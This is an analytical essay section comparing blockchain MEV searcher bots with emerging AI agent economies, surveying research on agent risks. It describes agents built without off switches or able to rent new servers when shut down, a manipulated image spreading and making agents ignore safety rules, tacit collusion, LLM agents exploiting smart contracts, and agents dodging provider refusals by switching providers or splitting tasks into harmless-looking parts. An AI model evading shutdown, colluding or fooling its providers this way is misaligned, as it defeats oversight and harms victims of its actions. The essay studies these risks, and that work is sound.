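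Some developers are trying to build agents without an off switch. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed people who work on agents that hold their own cryptographic keys inside sealed processors, the kind of hardware that BuilderNet uses. Such an agent has no kill switch unless its developer adds one, which brings back the human control that the design was meant to remove. But one interviewee said most of today's agents fail if somebody cuts off their data feeds or their access to outside software.

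Spore.fun, an experiment with self-reproducing agents, added a switch that stops an agent whose market value has fallen for two weeks. The switch removes unpopular agents whether or not they are harmful, so an agent that made money by cheating people could survive.

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect that agents will soon be able to pay for their own operation without human help. Such an agent would be harder to stop than any searcher bot described so far if it could also rent a new server whenever somebody shut down the old one, but it would need to find suppliers willing to serve it.

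### Crashes, contagion and the rules of the market

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) classify agent economies by whether somebody designed them and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy. They expect an unplanned, highly permeable economy to emerge by default. They draw their main warning from the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. They also foresee "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal AI assistants bargain with each other far faster than people can, and people with better assistants get better deals.

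One suggested remedy is a separate currency for agents, which would partly insulate everyone else from a crash. Searcher bots trade the same tokens that people hold, so people have no such insulation from them. But having an operator doesn't by itself prevent a machine-driven crash, as the trading venues' own liquidations in October 2025 showed.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats agents as a network, in which parts that work well separately can fail together. It reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions the model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96 percent at first to below 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so these figures are weak evidence of current error rates, but they illustrate how small errors accumulate when each agent works from another's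 output.

The same work describes simulations of up to a million agents in which one manipulated image made agents ignore their safety rules and pass the image on. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, the image would reach a million agents in about 20 steps.

Only one of these arguments draws directly on MEV. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, cite it as evidence that well-behaved agents are not enough if the market's rules reward bad behaviour. An agent that learns from experience may discover that racing, delaying or manipulating the order of trades is profitable. They want designers to specify a market's rules formally, so that people can work out in advance which behaviour the rules allow.

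The history of searcher bots supports this argument well. Flashblocks on Base and Timeboost on Arbitrum changed how bots competed, although the bots' operators were still seeking profit. But both changes had side effects, and someone reading a formal description of the rules might not have predicted that Arbitrum's two main bidders would stop bidding against each other.

### What can language models already do in this market?

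A language model is too slow to compete for most trades directly, but it can write a program that does. Wen and colleagues took this approach with their system, EVAGE. They needed at most 2.4 hours to adapt any one of six strategies to another chain, and later adaptations reused code from earlier ones. In tests, most of the finished bots for simple exchange pools could plan a trade within about 10 milliseconds.

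The agents also made mistakes that an experienced programmer might have avoided. A change meant to improve one strategy earned 496 ETH in simulation, while the original earned 761. The agents used a search method that looks for a single peak in profits, but profits rose and then levelled off, so the search stopped too early. Human experts had also reviewed the reproduced strategies that the agents started from, so the process was less automatic than the paper's summary suggests.

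Finding flaws in contracts is potentially more lucrative, and the evidence from 2026 on how well agents do it conflicts. In March, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested agents on 22 real incidents chosen so that the models could not have seen them in training. The best agent detected 65 percent of the flaws, but no agent carried out a complete exploit. In June, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of 43.7 percent on exploitation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working through the coding tool Codex, made $57.4 million in simulated profit across 200 cases. The run cost $2.39 per case, or less than $500 in total.

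Chance alone can't explain a gap this large. Newer models probably account for some of it, and differences in the agents' tasks may too. Huang and colleagues also drew their cases from a public collection of past exploits, so the models may have seen some of the solutions. The agents made their profits on copies of historical blockchains, where no rivals competed for the money. Even so, at these prices an attacker could afford to examine thousands of contracts and fail on most of them.

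The best score for repairing flaws was only 23.4 percent. If agents remain better at exploiting flaws than repairing them outside the benchmark, cheap agents will help thieves more than defenders, at least for contracts that nobody can pause.

An AI agent that found a flaw would still have to hide its attack from generalised front-runners, so it would have the same reason as a human thief to send it privately to a builder.

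Bots can exploit agents in ordinary trading too. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) notes that agents using the public mempool expose themselves to searchers, and that capable agents may become searchers themselves. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* examines the risk to agents that arbitrage between chains through a bridge, which takes about 242 seconds on average. The first half of the trade is public, so an attacker can buy on the second chain before the agent's tokens arrive. In the paper's simulations, moderate randomness cut this exposure by more than half and cost the agent only a little profit.

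The weakness comes from following a fixed rule, though, rather than from using AI. One of the bots in the 2018 Free Coin auction already seems to have based its bids on what it expected its rival to do next. An agent that reasons through each decision anew should be harder to predict, unless the attacker can run the same model on the same public information.

### Where does the comparison hold?

AI agents, like searcher bots, belong to many people and firms, and nobody operates them all. But searcher firms generally write their own programs, while thousands of AI agents may rely on a model hosted by one company. Hu and colleagues note that such a company can stop an agent immediately by banning its account. Agents that use a hosted model are therefore easier to stop in large numbers than searcher bots. Operators can avoid this control by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

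Reaction times support the comparison more strongly. Language models are slower than searcher bots, but they only have to be faster than the people who might intervene. In the thefts that Elem and Talmon timed, keyholders typically took about half an hour to contain the damage. An agent that needed a minute for each step could take about 30 steps in that time. Checking an agent's permissions beforehand is therefore likely to prevent more harm than pausing it afterwards, as in Aave's oracle error of March 2026.

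Tacit cooperation of the kind Daian and colleagues modelled could also carry over to AI agents, although it depends on spotting a rival's cheating quickly. Agents that bargain privately would find cheating harder to detect, but they could negotiate in words. Inverso and colleagues mention that agents may learn to avoid competing too hard.

How readily agents cooperate may also depend on the underlying model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Agents based on Claude cooperated roughly 80 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60 percent. All three models are now out of date. Cooperation was desirable in that experiment, but the same tendency among sellers in a market could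 raise prices for customers.

Errors could spread further among AI agents than among the bots. Aave's false price did not spread to other markets, but an AI agent might repeat a false claim to other agents, which could act on it and pass it on.

Adding more agents to check the work may not help much. *SoK*, an October 2026 survey of agent economies, uses a standard formula for how many independent opinions a committee is worth:

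effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, a committee of seven is equivalent to 1.75 independent members, and a committee of 100 to just under two. In the survey's own test, committees of small models approved a median of 44 or 45 of the 72 answers that people had rated below the required standard, at every committee size from one to seven. Shared errors weren't the only cause, since five of the eight models each approved more than half of those answers alone.

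### Where does it break down?

A searcher bot has one goal and a fixed way of pursuing it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) contrasts a Bitcoin miner, which similarly follows a protocol, with an AI agent, which can change its plan, use new tools and choose whom to deal with. The bots' responses to rule changes such as Flashblocks are therefore a poor guide to how AI agents would respond. If an agent can rewrite a strategy in a couple of hours, a rule that discourages one technique may work only briefly.

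AI agents can also try to persuade each other, so they can exploit more than the order of transactions. *SoK* defines "generative extractable value" as the extra amount somebody can gain by controlling the order of actions, the messages an agent receives or the context in which it decides, compared with an honest market where agents see only the facts.

Suppose two agents bid for an advertising slot worth $10 to one and $9.50 to the other. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, $9.50. Then suppose the seller's pitch contains no new facts but raises both bids by a dollar. The same agent wins and pays $10.50, which is more than the slot is worth to it. The seller gains a dollar without controlling the order of anything. Sealed bids would not prevent this, because the pitch changes the bids before anyone submits them.

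A searcher bot can set a trade to reverse automatically if it loses money, but an AI agent can't undo an email or a hotel booking so easily. A smart contract can hold payment until somebody approves the work, but it can't judge most work itself. *SoK* ran 3,840 test payments based on AI evaluators' decisions, and every payment or refund matched the decision, even when people disagreed with the evaluator about the quality of the work.

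Bots also pay gas for each attempt, which gives them some reason to limit their failures, even though gas was too cheap on Base to deter blind probing. Many of an AI agent's actions, such as sending an enquiry to a shop, cost the agent very little but use up somebody else's time. According to *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, AI agents had made 140 million blockchain payments worth $43 million by early 2026, or about 31 cents each. A charge of one cent per attempt would add little to such a payment, but if an agent failed 190 times for each success, as Base's blind bots did on average, the failures would add $1.90.

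The comparison is weakest on how much outsiders will be able to observe. Researchers have counted sandwiches, failed bids and builders' market shares because the bots' transactions go through a public ledger. AI agents can act through email, company databases and private marketplaces, which leave no common record. If agents in such markets began to keep prices high, outsiders might have less evidence than Daian and colleagues, who still could not rule out ordinary competition.

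### Will agents also depend on a few intermediaries?

The most useful lesson from searcher bots may be that an open market can come to depend on a few firms even when no one restricts entry. No published comparison tests whether agent economies will develop in the same way. The bots' history suggests that this would require participants to compete for something scarce, gain by hiding their plans, and get better service from larger intermediaries.

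Tomašev and colleagues give the example of two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation, which could meet all three conditions. Routine translation would be much less likely to meet them.

| Condition | Ethereum blocks | Holiday rooms | Routine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Only one transaction can run first | Few good rooms on popular dates | Many agents can do the work |
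| Gains from privacy | Rivals copy visible trades | Sellers could exploit a known budget | Texts may be confidential, but nobody is racing |
| Returns to scale | Large builders win more blocks | Large brokers offer more rooms | A small provider may do just as well |

Suppose one broker can offer half of a town's rooms and another can offer 5 percent. An assistant that reveals its user's budget to only one broker can choose from ten times as many rooms if it picks the larger one. As the larger broker attracts more customers, hotels have more reason to list rooms with it, which gives it still more rooms to offer. This resembles the loop between exclusive order flow and market share that favoured Titan.

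If any of these conditions is missing, the assistant has less reason to rely on one broker. With plenty of rooms, it could try several brokers one at a time. If revealing the budget did no harm, it could ask all of them at once, much as searchers can send a bundle to every builder when they don't mind who reads it. If small brokers found rooms as quickly as large ones, privacy alone would give it no reason to prefer the largest.

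Scale can also favour some participants over others. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) notes that some opportunities attract many searchers, while others go repeatedly to those with lasting advantages in capital, algorithms or private information. Agents with better models and more money could have a similar advantage even in a market with no dominant broker.

The three conditions may make concentration likely but not inevitable, since Ethereum is only one example and its builder market was once less concentrated. Agents could also come to depend on a few companies without any of these conditions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* expects many agents to share a small number of underlying models, because few companies can afford to train the best ones. The chokepoints would then come from the cost of building a model rather than from competition for a place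 in a queue.

### Would the intermediaries stop harm?

A few intermediaries would be easier to regulate than millions of agents, but they might not want to stop harmful agents. An intermediary earns money from its customers, and the victim of a harmful transaction often isn't one of them. For example, builders took payments from the bots that emptied sBOLD, though apparently no one decided to help the thieves.

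Law and reputation can outweigh fees, as when relays excluded Tornado Cash transactions and Jito closed its mempool. But in both cases, some of the business moved elsewhere.

AI agents might get around refusals even more easily than sanctioned transactions did. A sanctioned transaction had to wait until Ethereum picked a proposer that would accept it, but an agent refused by one model provider can immediately send the same request to another. If nine out of ten equally good providers refused, the agent would lose only the time it took to find the tenth. Refusal would work better if the willing providers had much weaker models, or if the agent needed something that only one company could supply.

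Model providers have more evidence of an agent's purpose than block builders do. A builder sees a transaction and what it pays, and may have no quick way to tell a rescue from a theft. A company that runs an agent's model also receives the agent's instructions and can examine its reasoning, which may reveal the purpose. But the company can be misled, and an agent that splits a task among several providers can give each one a part that looks harmless.
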